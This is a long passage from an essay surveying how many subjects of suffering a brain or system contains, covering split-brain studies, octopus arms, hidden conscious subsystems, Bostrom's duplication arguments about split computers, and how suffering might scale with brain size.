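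The theory does need some rule of this kind, because without one every overlapping set with a φ above zero would be a subject. Six units could contain as many as 63 subjects, and a brain in pain might contain more sufferers than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a different rule could also prevent this, such as one that treats heavily overlapping sets as a single subject with blurred edges. The exclusion rule is therefore better seen as a hypothesis about how to count subjects than as something we can learn directly from experience.

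### Electromagnetic fields

The boundary problem is the question of why an experience includes some physical events and not their neighbours. Electromagnetic field theories try to solve it by identifying experience with the field that the brain's electrical activity produces, rather than with the neurons. They appeal partly because a field is continuous, so nothing has to join separate cells together. Barrett and colleagues recommend restating IIT in terms of fields, because fundamental physics describes the world with continuous fields rather than separate units that change in steps. Neurons would still matter because they allow complex patterns to form in the field. But continuity makes the border of a subject harder to find. The brain's field weakens with distance but doesn't stop at the skull, and it merges with the fields of everything nearby. A field theory therefore needs a rule for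 dividing what exists into subjects, which Barrett and colleagues have not yet worked out.

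## Whether one brain can hold several sufferers

Nobody can yet measure where one subject ends and another begins, so researchers have to rely mainly on behaviour to judge how many subjects a brain contains. A grieving person with toothache ordinarily experiences both together. Two friends, one with toothache and one grieving, have the same two experiences between them, but neither has both. If parallel processes jointly make up suffering, something must make the processes in one brain more like the one person's toothache and grief than like the two friends'.

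Two experiences are phenomenally unified if there is something it is like to have them together, beyond what it is like to have each. The philosopher Tim Bayne's unity thesis holds that all the experiences a person has at one time are unified in this way, as parts of a single overall experience. In *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis*, Bayne points out that anyone who offers a counterexample must show that some creature has two experiences at once, and then that the two are not unified.

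For the first step, researchers usually rely on what people say about their experiences. Bayne thinks intentional action can also be enough evidence of consciousness, since we assume a lioness tracking a gazelle is conscious of it. This matters because a second sufferer in a human brain would probably be unable to speak. But actions can mislead. Three people with blindsight, who deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, learned to signal a flash there by blinking or pressing a key. When they had to say "yes" instead, they did no better than chance. Bayne thinks the fewer kinds of response a signal can guide, the weaker the evidence that anyone experienced it.

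The second step relies on failures to combine information. A reader who sees "cob" and "web" as parts of one experience will normally read "cobweb". Someone who can't combine the two halves may have two separate experiences, or may not know the word. The bottleneck that delays the second of two decisions can also keep unified experiences from guiding the same response. Even people with healthy brains, asked to report a light by blinking, pressing a button and speaking all at once, sometimes press the button but don't say "yes", and don't notice the omission. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that they contain more than one subject.

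### Split brains

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Signals from the left side of a person's view go to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. After the operation, a patient who is shown an object on the left often denies having seen anything, but picks out the correct object with the left hand.

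de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, describe a patient called Joe who saw the word "Texas" on his left. He drew a cowboy hat with his left hand and could not explain why. In another experiment, a digit appeared on his left and he guessed aloud what it was, while his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right. This looks like a game between two players. But Joe may have known the digit all along and used the game to help himself say it.

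*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes a failure much like Bayne's "cobweb" case. A patient called J.W. saw the word "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. With his left hand he drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. Other split-brain patients searched a display for a target about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides of their view, but dividing it did not help people with intact brains. Split-brain patients can also match pictures shown on the left to related items and remember them for later tests, which is far more than people with blindsight can do. Volz and colleagues conclude that the right hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness.

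In *Split brain* (2017), Pinto and colleagues concluded instead that their two patients had divided perception but undivided consciousness. As expected, the patients could not compare images on opposite sides of their field of view, but they could report an image anywhere in it with either hand or in words.

Volz and colleagues replied that the hemispheres might be passing each other cues, such as tiny movements of the eyes or face. An earlier patient, L.B., could name digits from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took longer for larger ones. He said he counted silently until one number "stood out". Each hemisphere can also partly control the hand on its own side, and fibres deeper in the brain may carry rough information about location. These explanations fit the finding that, when information had to cross, Pinto's patient could say where an image was but not what it was. Pinto and colleagues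 objected that responses were no slower in those cases. Volz and colleagues answered that years of practice could have made the cues very fast, which would also make them hard to rule out.

Researchers from both sides, including Pinto and Volz, agreed in their joint 2020 review that the evidence could not settle whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two. de Haan and colleagues say that there might be two agents who coordinate their behaviour, or one agent whose experience is poorly integrated, as when a film's sound is out of step with the picture. Patients seem socially ordinary and report feeling unchanged, but this is weaker evidence for a single subject than it appears, because their spoken reports come from the left hemisphere.

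Most of these experiments concern vision, and pain may be less divided. The review cites Fabri and colleagues' finding that stimulating pain receptors in one hand activated a sensory area in both hemispheres. *An information integration theory of consciousness* adds that the two hemispheres seem to share emotional arousal, probably because they receive the same signals from below the cortex. A split-brain patient might therefore have two visual experiences but only one pain. However, activity on both sides could also mean two pains with a common cause.

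### A centimetre of fibres

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compares three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery with a fourth, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. According to UC Santa Barbara, BT's surgeon had intended to cut all of it but stopped when an artery became dangerously congested.

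The table gives the number of correct answers out of the number of trials. LJ did not complete the finger-counting test.

| Test | Must information cross? | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count fingers shown on the right, aloud | No | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | – |
| Count fingers shown on the left, aloud | Yes | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | – |
| Show where a touch was, on the same hand | No | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
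| Show where a touch was, on the other hand | Yes | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name an object held in the right hand | No | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | Yes | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

BT did almost equally well whether or not information had to cross, while the other three did much worse when it did. TJ insisted that she felt nothing when she held an object in her left hand, although she could use her left thumb to show where someone had touched that hand.

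There were few trials, and some differences between patients are less clear than the overall pattern. Bekir and colleagues count BT's score of 4 out of 5 on left-hand objects as success and NR's 3 out of 5 as chance, so one more correct answer would have put NR in the success category too. They also report that their patients showed no sign of the unified control of action that Pinto's group had found. But they mostly tested whether patients could count fingers, name objects or match touches between hands, whereas the best evidence for unified control came from tests of whether patients could tell if and where an image had appeared.

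BT's results are more informative. In a companion study, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, brain scans also showed normal coordination between his hemispheres. If a split-brain patient is two subjects because too little information passes between the hemispheres, a small fraction of the usual connection may be enough to make a single subject.

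Bekir and colleagues suggest that the hemispheres may need a minimum level of connection to reorganise. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the neuroscientist Christof Koch cites partly and completely split brains as support for a prediction based on integrated information theory's exclusion rule. But on almost any theory, we would expect patients to be able to combine information when enough of it crosses between the hemispheres. Time may also matter as much as the number of fibres. Another patient with a similar remnant still had some disconnection a few months after surgery, whereas researchers first tested BT nearly six years after his. If BT's operation did create a second subject, the two subjects may have merged before he was tested.

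### The octopus

An octopus has a central brain and a large cluster of nerve cells in each of its eight arms, with few connections between the arms and the brain. An amputated arm can still grasp things and pull away from a pinprick. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore thinks we should at least consider whether an octopus has several selves, one for the brain and one for each arm.

Joe Gottlieb, who examined this possibility for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is sceptical. He puts the chance that an octopus normally contains nine subjects capable of welfare at no more than 2.5%. He raises that limit to 3.5% for rare situations, such as when the arms have been amputated. He puts the chance that a split-brain patient is more than one subject at 10% at most.

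Gottlieb's figure for split brains reflects his doubts about an argument by the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter. Schechter starts from the claim that each hemisphere can support experience. She argues that experiences in different hemispheres are not phenomenally unified, because the patient can't use them together in speech and action, and concludes that the patient is two subjects. Gottlieb objects that people may have unified experiences that they can't use together, which is also Bayne's view.

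Schechter's argument is even weaker for the octopus, because we can't assume that an arm on its own supports experience. Gottlieb finds some evidence that each arm has a simple mind, but none that it is conscious. Some researchers treat the ability to learn a connection between two events separated by a gap in time as a sign of consciousness, and as far as anyone knows, an arm can't do this. Pulling away from a pin isn't enough to show that an arm is conscious either, since people with a completely severed spinal cord withdraw a leg they can't feel.

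There is better evidence that the whole octopus feels pain. In an experiment by Robyn Crook, octopuses injected with acid groomed the injured spot until she numbed it with a local anaesthetic. They also preferred the chamber where they had received the anaesthetic to the one where they had received the acid. Crook found that the central brain, rather than the arms, processes the injury signals. Gottlieb infers that an octopus may feel pain in an arm without the arm itself feeling any.

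These credences are judgements, not calculations, and they depend heavily on Gottlieb's assumption that an animal is one subject unless there is good evidence otherwise. That assumption is a sensible starting point, but an arm that did suffer might have few ways to show it, so the absence of signs is weaker evidence against suffering in an arm than in a whole animal.

### Hidden subjects in ordinary brains

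Split brains and octopuses have unusually weak connections between their parts. According to the conscious subsystems hypothesis, even a fully connected brain has parts with experiences of their own, which the person who speaks for that brain can't access. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, set out the argument as follows:

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated alone.
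2. A part that would be conscious alone is still conscious when it belongs to a larger conscious system.
3. So some parts of ordinary brains are conscious.

This conclusion implies hidden sufferers only if some of the parts' experiences feel bad and belong to someone other than the person. But the parts might have only neutral experiences, and an ache that goes unnoticed during a film might still be the viewer's own.

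The second premise rests on Block's nation of China, a thought experiment in which people with radios imitate a brain. If the nation is conscious, then one mind can contain others, because the people in it are conscious too. But these people keep their whole brains and live their own lives between radio calls. A group of neurons in a brain constantly receives signals that it would not receive alone, and these could change its activity enough to affect whether it is conscious. Block's case shows at most that some conscious parts stay conscious inside a larger mind.

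Supporters defend the first premise by appealing to theories of consciousness. St. Jules has argued that workspace theory gives no principled reason to require a broadcast to the whole brain, so a broadcast within a small group of neurons might be enough for consciousness. Recurrent loops, which other theories link to consciousness, are also common in small circuits. Zeki holds that separate visual areas produce their own experiences, which he calls micro-consciousnesses. Supporters also point out that some insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons. If those insects are conscious, much larger circuits in a human brain might be too.

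### Suffering subroutines

At Reducing Suffering, Tomasik makes a broader case for "suffering subroutines", parts of brains, bodies and other systems that would suffer even though they are usually too simple to say so. He takes the word "subroutine" from programming, where it means a part of a program that performs a particular task. He finds only differences of degree between people and simpler subroutines, since all of them take in information, process it and act on the result. He also says that a person's failure to detect an experience in some part of their brain does not show that there is none, just as the nation of China could not detect its citizens' feelings by introspection.

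If there are such parts, they could suffer while the person felt fine. Tomasik suggests that the nervous system of the gut, which works largely on its own, might be slightly conscious. If alcohol made it suffer, someone could enjoy a drink that hurt a part of them. (He is only imagining that alcohol has this effect.)

Tomasik also considers coalitions of neurons that lose the competition for the global workspace. When someone sees a garden hose, one coalition may represent it as a snake and begin to trigger a stress response before another represents it as harmless and wins. The losing coalition might have a frustrated desire to escape, or it might only have supplied evidence, without any preference about the outcome. The case for frustration would be stronger if losing coalitions changed their strategy to avoid losing again, but he doubts that they send themselves any signal of dislike.

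Rather than choose between these interpretations, Tomasik proposes to count each according to how well it fits. For a system P and concepts C₁, C₂ and so on, such as "frustrated desire", his formula is

value(P) = Σ value(Cᵢ) × plausibility(P, Cᵢ)

where the plausibilities add up to 1. If a frustrated desire has a value of −100 and the concept fits a losing coalition with a plausibility of 0.001, it contributes −0.1. The formula makes it possible to give simple systems a little weight, but the requirement that the plausibilities add up to 1 causes trouble. A woman in agony also fits the concepts "mammal" and "taxpayer", and each concept we add leaves less plausibility for "agony", though her pain is no milder. Tomasik himself is undecided about how much simple subroutines matter, and says that most present-day software hardly moves him.

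### What a part would need in order to suffer

Fischer and colleagues give the conscious subsystems hypothesis a very low probability, partly because researchers test theories of consciousness against people's reports. If feedback between brain regions reliably accompanies reported experiences, it is a good sign of experience in humans, but we can't infer much from feedback in a small group of neurons that can't report anything. Some theorists claim that consciousness consists of feedback, which would apply to small circuits too, but that claim goes much further than the evidence from reports.

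Their other objection is that functionalism doesn't support the first premise, because it holds that a state is a pain only if it has the right relations to the senses, other mental states and behaviour. A human brain contains many groups of about 200,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has, but that doesn't mean they are connected in the way a fly's mind requires. A fly's brain evolved to keep a whole fly alive by finding food and avoiding danger, while a group of neurons in a human brain evolved to do a small part of a larger job. Fischer and colleagues add that bad feelings may depend on functions such as selective attention, which a brain is unlikely to carry out thousands of times at once.

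This is a strong objection to the claim that every group of neurons of a certain size contains a sufferer, but it is less decisive against the idea that a brain contains any hidden sufferers. A part of a human brain need not work exactly like a fly to suffer, and its inputs and outputs could be signals from and to the rest of the brain instead of light and movement. A supporter of the hypothesis would still have to identify a part whose states guide what it does roughly as pain guides an animal. Fischer and colleagues know of no evidence that such parts exist.

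The philosopher Luke Roelofs thinks a cerebral hemisphere is a much better candidate than a small circuit. Some people who have had one hemisphere removed can still say they are conscious, so the first premise needs no support from a theory here. A hemisphere also meets much of the functionalist requirement, since it receives signals from the senses and controls a hand. *Hemispheric disparity theory* likewise argues that each hemisphere has everything existing models require for consciousness.

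A more extreme operation, hemispherotomy, leaves a damaged hemisphere in the skull but cuts nearly all of its connections. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* reports that a network usually active during rest continues to work there. We don't know whether the hemisphere is conscious. If it were in pain, it could not show it through speech or movement, so researchers could not use reports or actions to complete the first of Bayne's two steps.

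Even if each hemisphere could be conscious alone, an intact brain need not contain two hidden subjects, because what happens in one hemisphere is normally available to the other. De Haan and colleagues note that the two-subject view of split brains seems to imply that both hemispheres were already conscious before surgery, and report this as a reason to doubt the view. Supporters of the conscious subsystems hypothesis would accept the implication. Alternatively, the surgery might turn one subject into two.

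### A brain minus one neuron

Roelofs also objects to the assumption that conscious subsystems would not overlap. A person who survives the removal of a hemisphere still has a midbrain, which lies below both hemispheres, so we know that a hemisphere and the midbrain together can be conscious. If an intact brain contained two such subjects, one for each hemisphere, both would include the same midbrain. If subjects can share parts, it is hard to say where one ends and another begins, and there may be no definite number of them.

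Counting sufferers this way can go badly wrong, as an extreme case shows. Anna has a toothache. If a surgeon removed a single neuron from her brain, the rest would still be conscious and her tooth would still hurt. By the second premise, the rest of her brain is therefore already conscious with that neuron in place. The same argument applies to almost any neuron, so it implies that Anna's head contains roughly 86 billion sufferers besides Anna. Leaving out two neurons at a time would add about 3.7 × 10²¹ more.

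It would be absurd to treat Anna's toothache as billions of times worse than we thought. We could avoid this by rejecting the second premise, as the exclusion rule does. We could also accept all the subjects but count painful experiences instead. Anna's brain and her brain minus one neuron rely on almost exactly the same activity, so there is one toothache however many subjects have it. In the same way, a shop with a hundred customers contains a hundred different groups of ninety-nine, but adding up what every group buys would count the same loaves many times.

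Counting experiences rather than subjects seems less fair when two subjects have little in common. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian twins joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue seems to let sensory signals pass between their brains. Their family noticed that Tatiana, who dislikes ketchup, tried to scrape it off her tongue when only Krista was eating it. The twins may have two matching experiences of the taste, or they may share one. If they shared a single experience of a burn, it would seem wrong to count their suffering only once.

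Distinguishing pain affect, or how unpleasant a pain is, from the sensation itself could resolve the problem. The twins might share the sensation of the burn's heat and location while each brain produced its own unpleasantness, just as Krista likes the taste of ketchup and Tatiana doesn't. There would then be two unpleasant experiences but only one sensation. In Anna's case, the overlapping subjects share nearly everything that makes the toothache unpleasant, so there is only one unpleasant experience.

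A split-brain patient with toothache could be like Anna or like the twins. If the unpleasantness arises in structures below the cortex that both hemispheres share, the patient has one suffering, even if two subjects feel it. If each hemisphere produces its own unpleasantness, there may be two sufferings. The tests on BT and the other three patients covered sight, touch, language and arranging patterned blocks, but not how unpleasant anything felt.

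## Whether parallel processing means more suffering

The two hemispheres of a split-brain patient receive different signals, so it is hard to say whether a second pain in such a brain would be a copy of the first or something new. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers the simpler case of two brains in exactly the same painful state. He argues that they would have two painful experiences, a view he calls Duplication. On the rival view, Unification, they would have a single experience that occurs in two places.

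If running a painful process twice produces two pains, a single brain that does much of its work in duplicate might suffer more than one that does the same work once.

### Two brains in the same pain

Under Unification, copying a brain that is in severe pain adds no pain, and neither does torturing a person if the resulting brain state already exists elsewhere. Bostrom finds this implausible. He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case chance has almost certainly produced every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain.

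His second argument is that Unification would make measurements useless as evidence. The faint radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers get a false reading of 3.1, but they are rare, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence of the true temperature. Under Unification, each possible observation would occur exactly once, so false readings would be as common as true ones.

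Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps matching pieces until all the tissue has changed places. If you were one of the brains, you would end up on the other side, but there would be no moment when you crossed the table. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, whichever one we call yours.

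The moral argument is the weakest part of Bostrom's case, because he infers a fact about experience from what we want to be able to condemn. An infinite universe is also awkward for Duplication. If the universe already contains infinitely many pains like the one a torturer causes, the total is infinite with or without that pain, although the torturer has still caused a pain that would not otherwise have occurred. Bostrom's appeal to intuition is more persuasive, because under Unification, whether a pinprick adds any pain to the world depends on what is happening, or once happened, in galaxies that have no influence on us.

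### Splitting a computer lengthwise

If two brains make two pains, there should be a point in the copying at which the second pain begins. To find it, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences, and imagines one built from copper wires. He splits it in four steps:

1. Current carries signals along a wire.
2. We imagine a plane running lengthwise through the wire, with no current crossing it.
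3. A thin insulating sheet replaces the imaginary plane.
4. Someone cuts through the sheet and moves the two halves far apart, adjusting the power so that each runs as the original did.

The same treatment splits every logic gate and memory cell. There is one stream of experience at the start and, given Duplication, there are two at the end. Imagining a plane has no effect on the computer, and the last step only moves apart two halves that already work independently. So Bostrom concludes that the second stream begins when the insulator goes in.

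Without the sheet, current can flow around an obstacle in the upper half of the wire by passing through the lower half. The sheet closes off that route. It also lets the two halves receive different inputs and work out different results, which the halves of a single wire could not do. Bostrom notes that Klein's account of computation, which depends on the dispositions of a system's parts, gives the same answer, because the two halves have no separate dispositions to conduct or block a signal until the sheet divides them.

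But no current was crossing the plane even before the sheet was inserted, so the sheet makes no difference to an undisturbed run. The second pain begins without any change in what the computer does. Anyone who took Maudlin's idle machinery to show that experience depends only on actual activity will find this hard to accept.

Campero and colleagues ask whether the insulator is needed, since the upper and lower halves of the wires each go through the right states without it. If that were enough, every such computer would contain at least two experiences, and we could find more by imagining more planes dividing the wires. Bostrom can answer that the halves do not count as separate parts until the insulator divides them. Functionalists need some answer of this kind. Pruss (2004) argues in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* that when someone makes a molecule-by-molecule copy of a person,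 standard functionalism absurdly implies that there are three persons, or perhaps only one, instead of two.

### Parallel parts that rejoin

A computer can also be partly split. Suppose every gate has a twin, and the outputs of each pair merge before they reach the next pair. If one twin stopped working, the other would keep the computation going, and the two rows of gates can never differ for longer than one operation. Bostrom concludes that doubling the gates in this way adds no experience, because a single gate does far too little to produce one.

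Bostrom then lengthens the insulated stretches. At first, two gates in a row work separately from their twins before the outputs rejoin, then many gates do, and eventually a large part of the computer works separately for a long time. At some point, an insulated stretch does enough processing to have produced an experience on its own. He holds that this part of the experience then exists twice and the rest only once. For example, a computer might have one view of a kitchen and two identical pains from a burn.

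Bostrom was writing about computers, but we can apply his rule to redundant neurons. In Luo's example, 100 neurons carry the same quantity and feed a single cell that averages them. If that quantity is the intensity of a burn, the rule implies that the signals do not add up to 100 burns or make one burn 100 times worse, because they merge after one step. This inference depends on how closely a brain resembles Bostrom's circuit. Real neurons are not identical, and many send signals to several targets, so two similar signals may have different effects before they merge.

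Long parallel pathways are a harder case. In the recordings from people with epilepsy, signals of painful stimuli reached the insula by two routes that hardly interacted at first. If both routes performed the same painful computation, and either could produce pain alone, Bostrom's rule would imply two pains until the routes joined. But the recordings give no reason to think that either route could produce pain alone. The claim that part of a brain would be conscious on its own is also the most doubtful step in the argument for hidden subjects.

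### Fractions of a pain

Bostrom also splits the computer by inserting a very thin insulator everywhere at once and gradually thickening it. He models a leaky insulator as a set of random switches, each of which lets a signal cross with probability P. P ranges from 1, where there is no insulation, to 0, where the halves are completely separate. If the switches are fixed before the run, the result is the same as with the insulated stretches, and some fragments may exist twice. If they keep changing and P is high, signals cross so often that the halves act as one computer.

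However, by an enormous coincidence, all the switches might block signals throughout a run, so that the halves work separately only by luck. Bostrom suggests that a system must be reliable to some degree to implement a computation. Since reliability comes in degrees, the number of experiences might be fractional, and such a run might contain 1.78 of them.

The same problem arises for one computer with unreliable parts. Suppose each gate gives the right output 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A run of 1,000 operations would be free of errors about once in 23,000 attempts, and a mind would need vastly more operations. Still, a lucky run could go through exactly the states of a painful experience. Bostrom places this computer in a series that runs from one with perfectly reliable gates to one whose gates produce random outputs. The first computer is in pain, while the last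 only happens to produce the same outputs.

He can't say that the computers in between have some fragments of the pain and lack others, because all their parts are equally unreliable. He also thinks it implausible that a tiny loss of reliability could end the pain suddenly. He concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly as reliability falls, so a computer might have 0.85 of a painful experience. That figure is only an illustration, and he gives no formula for calculating it.

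The 0.85 of a pain would feel exactly like a whole one. Bostrom explains how there could still be less pain by comparing this with a change from two people having a certain pain to only one having it. There is less pain afterwards, but it feels the same to the person who still has it. This idea also weakens Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips, which relies on the claim that it is implausible for someone's experiences to fade without their noticing. If only the quantity faded, there would be no change to notice. Bostrom points out that this removes one argument for Chalmers's conclusion but doesn't refute the conclusion.

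Bostrom's reasoning seems weakest where he infers the amount of pain in a particular run from the computer's reliability. If pain depends only on what happens, an unreliable computer that happens to run without error produces the full amount of pain, just as a rickety bridge that happens to hold takes a walker all the way across. But that view also implies that gates with random outputs would produce agony if the outputs happened to be right.

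Bostrom also allows a middle position, in which it may be indeterminate whether an unreliable computer implements the program, and fractions may be a way of making our concept of a mind more precise. In that case, "0.85 of a pain" partly reflects a decision about how to use words.

If reliability does affect quantity, redundant parts could matter. If three gates are each right 95 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 99.3 per cent of the time. By this reasoning, which is not in Bostrom's paper, redundancy could raise the quantity of a pain towards one but never past it.

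### The slicing problem

Percy and Gómez-Emilsson propose a version of Bostrom's insulator that can be inserted and removed. As Campero and colleagues describe it, the computer in this version consists of logic gates that run on water, where a stream in a pipe stands for 1 and an empty pipe for 0. Pressing a button slides a thin sheet lengthwise through every pipe and gate, which leaves two computers running the same program with half the water each. Another press removes the sheet.

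If the program produces pain and Bostrom is right, the first press creates a second pain and the next press ends it. Ten rounds of halving would turn one pain into 1,024 without adding any water. This is the slicing problem, and some people will see it as a reason to doubt that computation is enough for suffering.

A functionalist could avoid the multiplication by accepting Unification, the view that identical computations share one experience. But then a small change to one of the halves would create a new sufferer just as easily. Unification would also let us reduce suffering in a way that hardly anyone would want. If three people had slightly different pains, making their brain states identical would turn three sufferings into one, and it might even be worth making the mildest pain worse to match the others.

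Paul Almond's view avoids the multiplication differently. Reducing Suffering quotes his claim that "the greater the degree of redundancy in the substrate, the greater the value" we should assign to it. Almond reasons that there are more ways to find a mind in a substrate with spare material. On this view, a computer with thick wires counts for more than a thin-wired one running the same program. Slicing the thick-wired computer in half produces two minds with half the value each, so the total stays the same.

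Almond's view, when applied to a brain, contradicts what Bostrom's rule suggested about redundant neurons. Suppose a disease killed 50 of Luo's 100 neurons and the average stayed nearly the same. The person would say a burn hurt as much as ever and would behave accordingly, but on Almond's view the burn would matter less than before.

In an essay on brain size, Tomasik leans towards Bostrom. He grants that someone could rearrange the matter of a Turing machine made of Lego into at least millions of tiny computers. But the matter in a universe where one small creature stubs its toe could also have formed a vast number of creatures stubbing theirs, and that doesn't make the one stubbed toe astronomically bad. This is a good reply to anyone who values thick wires because they could be divided. It is less effective against Almond, who thinks the extra copies are in some sense already there, but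 his view brings back the difficulty of counting an experience for every way of dividing a wire.

### Do bigger brains suffer more?

A computer with thick wires can run the same program as one with thin wires, but a human brain does many things that a mouse brain doesn't. Tomasik is undecided about whether this extra processing makes human suffering matter more, and his essay gives arguments on both sides.

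One argument that brain size matters comes from Robert Wiblin, who imagines a Mouse+ with a mouse's brain and a lot of extra machinery. It can do everything the mouse can and more, so the extra abilities should perhaps count for something. Tomasik also notes that big brains carry out more operations in parallel. For example, the regions that seem to generate pleasure take up about a cubic centimetre in humans and a cubic millimetre in rodents, a thousandfold difference. In that sense, he says, the relevant processes "happen more" in a bigger animal.

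His main argument against giving weight to size is that a signal's strength depends on the other signals it competes with. In his example, Harry is exercising to music, and his brain is producing 500 messages of enjoyment, when 500 neurons signal pain in his knee. After a minute only 50 neurons signal pain, and Harry decides that his knee is fine. Sam, a snail, has 5 messages of enjoyment when an electric shock produces 50 of pain, and he recoils at once. Fifty pain messages overwhelm Sam, though Harry barely notices the same number.

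Carl Shulman objected that if all Harry's pleasures and pains became ten times weaker, he could still make the same choices but would remember his earlier feelings as stronger. So the absolute level of feeling seems to matter as well. Tomasik answered that Sam would also report stronger feelings in the past, and that the comparison is still relative to where each of them started.

The relative view has an absurd consequence in the extreme case. Many computer chips contain a branch predictor, a circuit that predicts which instructions the chip will run next. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so a wrong one is the circuit's worst possible outcome. If only relative strength mattered, a wrong prediction would be as bad as a zebra's being eaten alive. Tomasik rejects this, so he must think that something besides relative strength matters, though it might be complexity instead of size.

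Parallel processing could also produce more unpleasant experiences without making any of them stronger. In Tomasik's example, one part of the brain calculates 3 + 1 = 4, another calculates −4 + 2 = −2, and each makes its result available to awareness. That seems like two conscious perceptions. If the brain adds all four numbers first, only the total of 2 reaches awareness, which seems like one perception. Tomasik warns that the line between conscious results and unconscious steps is arbitrary, but his example suggests that the number of operations matters less than where their results come together, as in Bostrom's circuits.

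### A million insects and a punch

Tomasik also tries to calculate how suffering grows with brain size. He treats a human brain of 10¹¹ neurons as a million "insects" with 10⁵ neurons each, and supposes that a tenth of them, or 100,000, are suffering at any ordinary moment. He then supposes that a punch in the face raises the number to 200,000, an increase of 100,000. Since 100,000 is 1,000,000 raised to the power 5/6, he suggests that the suffering from an injury grows with the 5/6 power of brain size.

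The subtraction and the exponent are correct, but one case can't establish a scaling law. The result also fits a rule that a punch makes a tenth of the parts suffer in a brain of any size, so suffering grows in proportion to size. For a smaller brain with 1,000 parts, the 5/6 rule predicts that about 316 extra parts suffer, and the proportional rule predicts 100. To choose between them, we would need the number for at least one other brain, and even the numbers for the human brain are invented.

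Tomasik contrasts the suffering from an injury, such as the punch, with the suffering in an animal's whole life. An insect that suffers a tenth of the time has one minute of suffering in ten minutes. Over the same ten minutes, the 100,000 parts of a human brain have a million minutes of experience between them, and if a tenth of that is suffering, the total is 100,000 minutes. He concludes that lifetime suffering grows in direct proportion to brain size, but only because he assumes that the same fraction of parts suffers in every brain. The same assumption would have made the suffering from the punch proportional to brain size too.

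He calls the examples contrived and says not to take them too seriously. They also assume that parts of a brain can suffer, which is far from established. His broader point doesn't depend on the numbers. A big brain may contain many more parts than a small one, but an injury need not make all of them suffer, because many will keep passing along information as usual.

As a rough rule for comparing species, he suggests weighting an animal by its number of neurons raised to a power between 0 and 1, perhaps 2/5. He chose 2/5 because it fits his intuition that a human matters at most 100 times as much as a cockroach. The table applies different powers to neuron counts of 86 billion for a human, 220 million for a chicken and 1 million for a cockroach.

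| Power of the neuron count | One human counts as much as | |
|---|---|---|
| | Chickens | Cockroaches |
| 0 (all animals equal) | 1 | 1 |
| 2/5 | 11 | 94 |
| 5/6 | 144 | about 13,000 |
| 1 (direct proportion) | about 390 | 86,000 |

The choice of power changes a human's weight relative to a cockroach's by a factor of up to 86,000, and so far only intuition supports any particular choice.

### Neuron counts

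Adam Shriver, writing for Rethink Priorities, argues against using neuron counts as the only measure of how much an animal's welfare matters. His first reason is that neuron counts are a poor guide to how much information a brain can process. Processing capacity also depends on how many connections the neurons have, how far apart they are, how fast signals travel and how soon a neuron can fire again. Some of these factors favour small brains.

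Shriver then considers whether more neurons mean more intelligence, and therefore more moral weight, but he doubts both steps. Most people don't think a child's pain matters less because the child would score lower on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even reduce suffering, since a person can make pain more bearable by remembering that it will soon end.

He also finds no reliable link between the amount of brain tissue and the strength of feelings. In one study, people with a thicker cortex in one region were more sensitive to pain, but other studies found more pain in people with less tissue in pain-related areas. The number of active neurons in a scan also does not show how much pain someone feels.

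Finally, an animal might need some minimum number of neurons for each ability that matters to its welfare. Shriver accepts this, but notes that bees have few neurons and can still recognise an object with one sense after learning it with another, and even play. He thinks testing for such abilities directly is better than guessing at them from neuron counts, though he would still include the counts as one weighted factor among several.

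This is a convincing case against multiplying a human's pain by 390 to compare it with a chicken's, but weaker evidence that the number of neurons doesn't matter. Differences in cortical thickness among people are tiny compared with the difference between a human and a bee, so a real effect could be hard to detect within one species and still be large across species. Shriver's argument also mostly concerns the intensity of feelings, and more neurons might add to suffering without making it more intense.

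### The size of an experience

One such possibility is that experiences differ in size. Trammell (2024), in *Experience size*, compares everything a person feels at one moment to the visual field. Someone who gains sight in a second eye sees more than before, and the things they could already see don't shrink to make room. Similarly, a person with an ache in both arms is worse off than a person with an equally intense ache in one. If a doctor cures one arm, the other can hurt just as much as before even though the patient feels better overall. Trammell concludes that the badness of an experience depends on how much of it hurts as well as how intensely.

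If so, a fly and a human could feel equally intense pain, but the human's pain would be much worse because the fly's experience has less room for pain. This idea differs from Tomasik's suggestion that bigger brains add sensory detail. More detail is like sharper eyesight, while a larger experience is like a wider field of view.

The clearest disagreement concerns split-brain patients. Trammell and Bob Fischer of Rethink Priorities both accept, at least in discussion, that cutting the corpus callosum produces two streams of experience. Fischer thinks each of the resulting subjects can feel about as good or as bad as the original person. If each has 0.99 of the original capacity, putting the patient in an ice bath is 1.98 times as bad as doing it to someone with an intact brain. Trammell thinks each stream is about half as big, so the ice bath is 0.99 times as bad in total. (Trammell adapted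 these figures from a discussion of a more gruesome example.)

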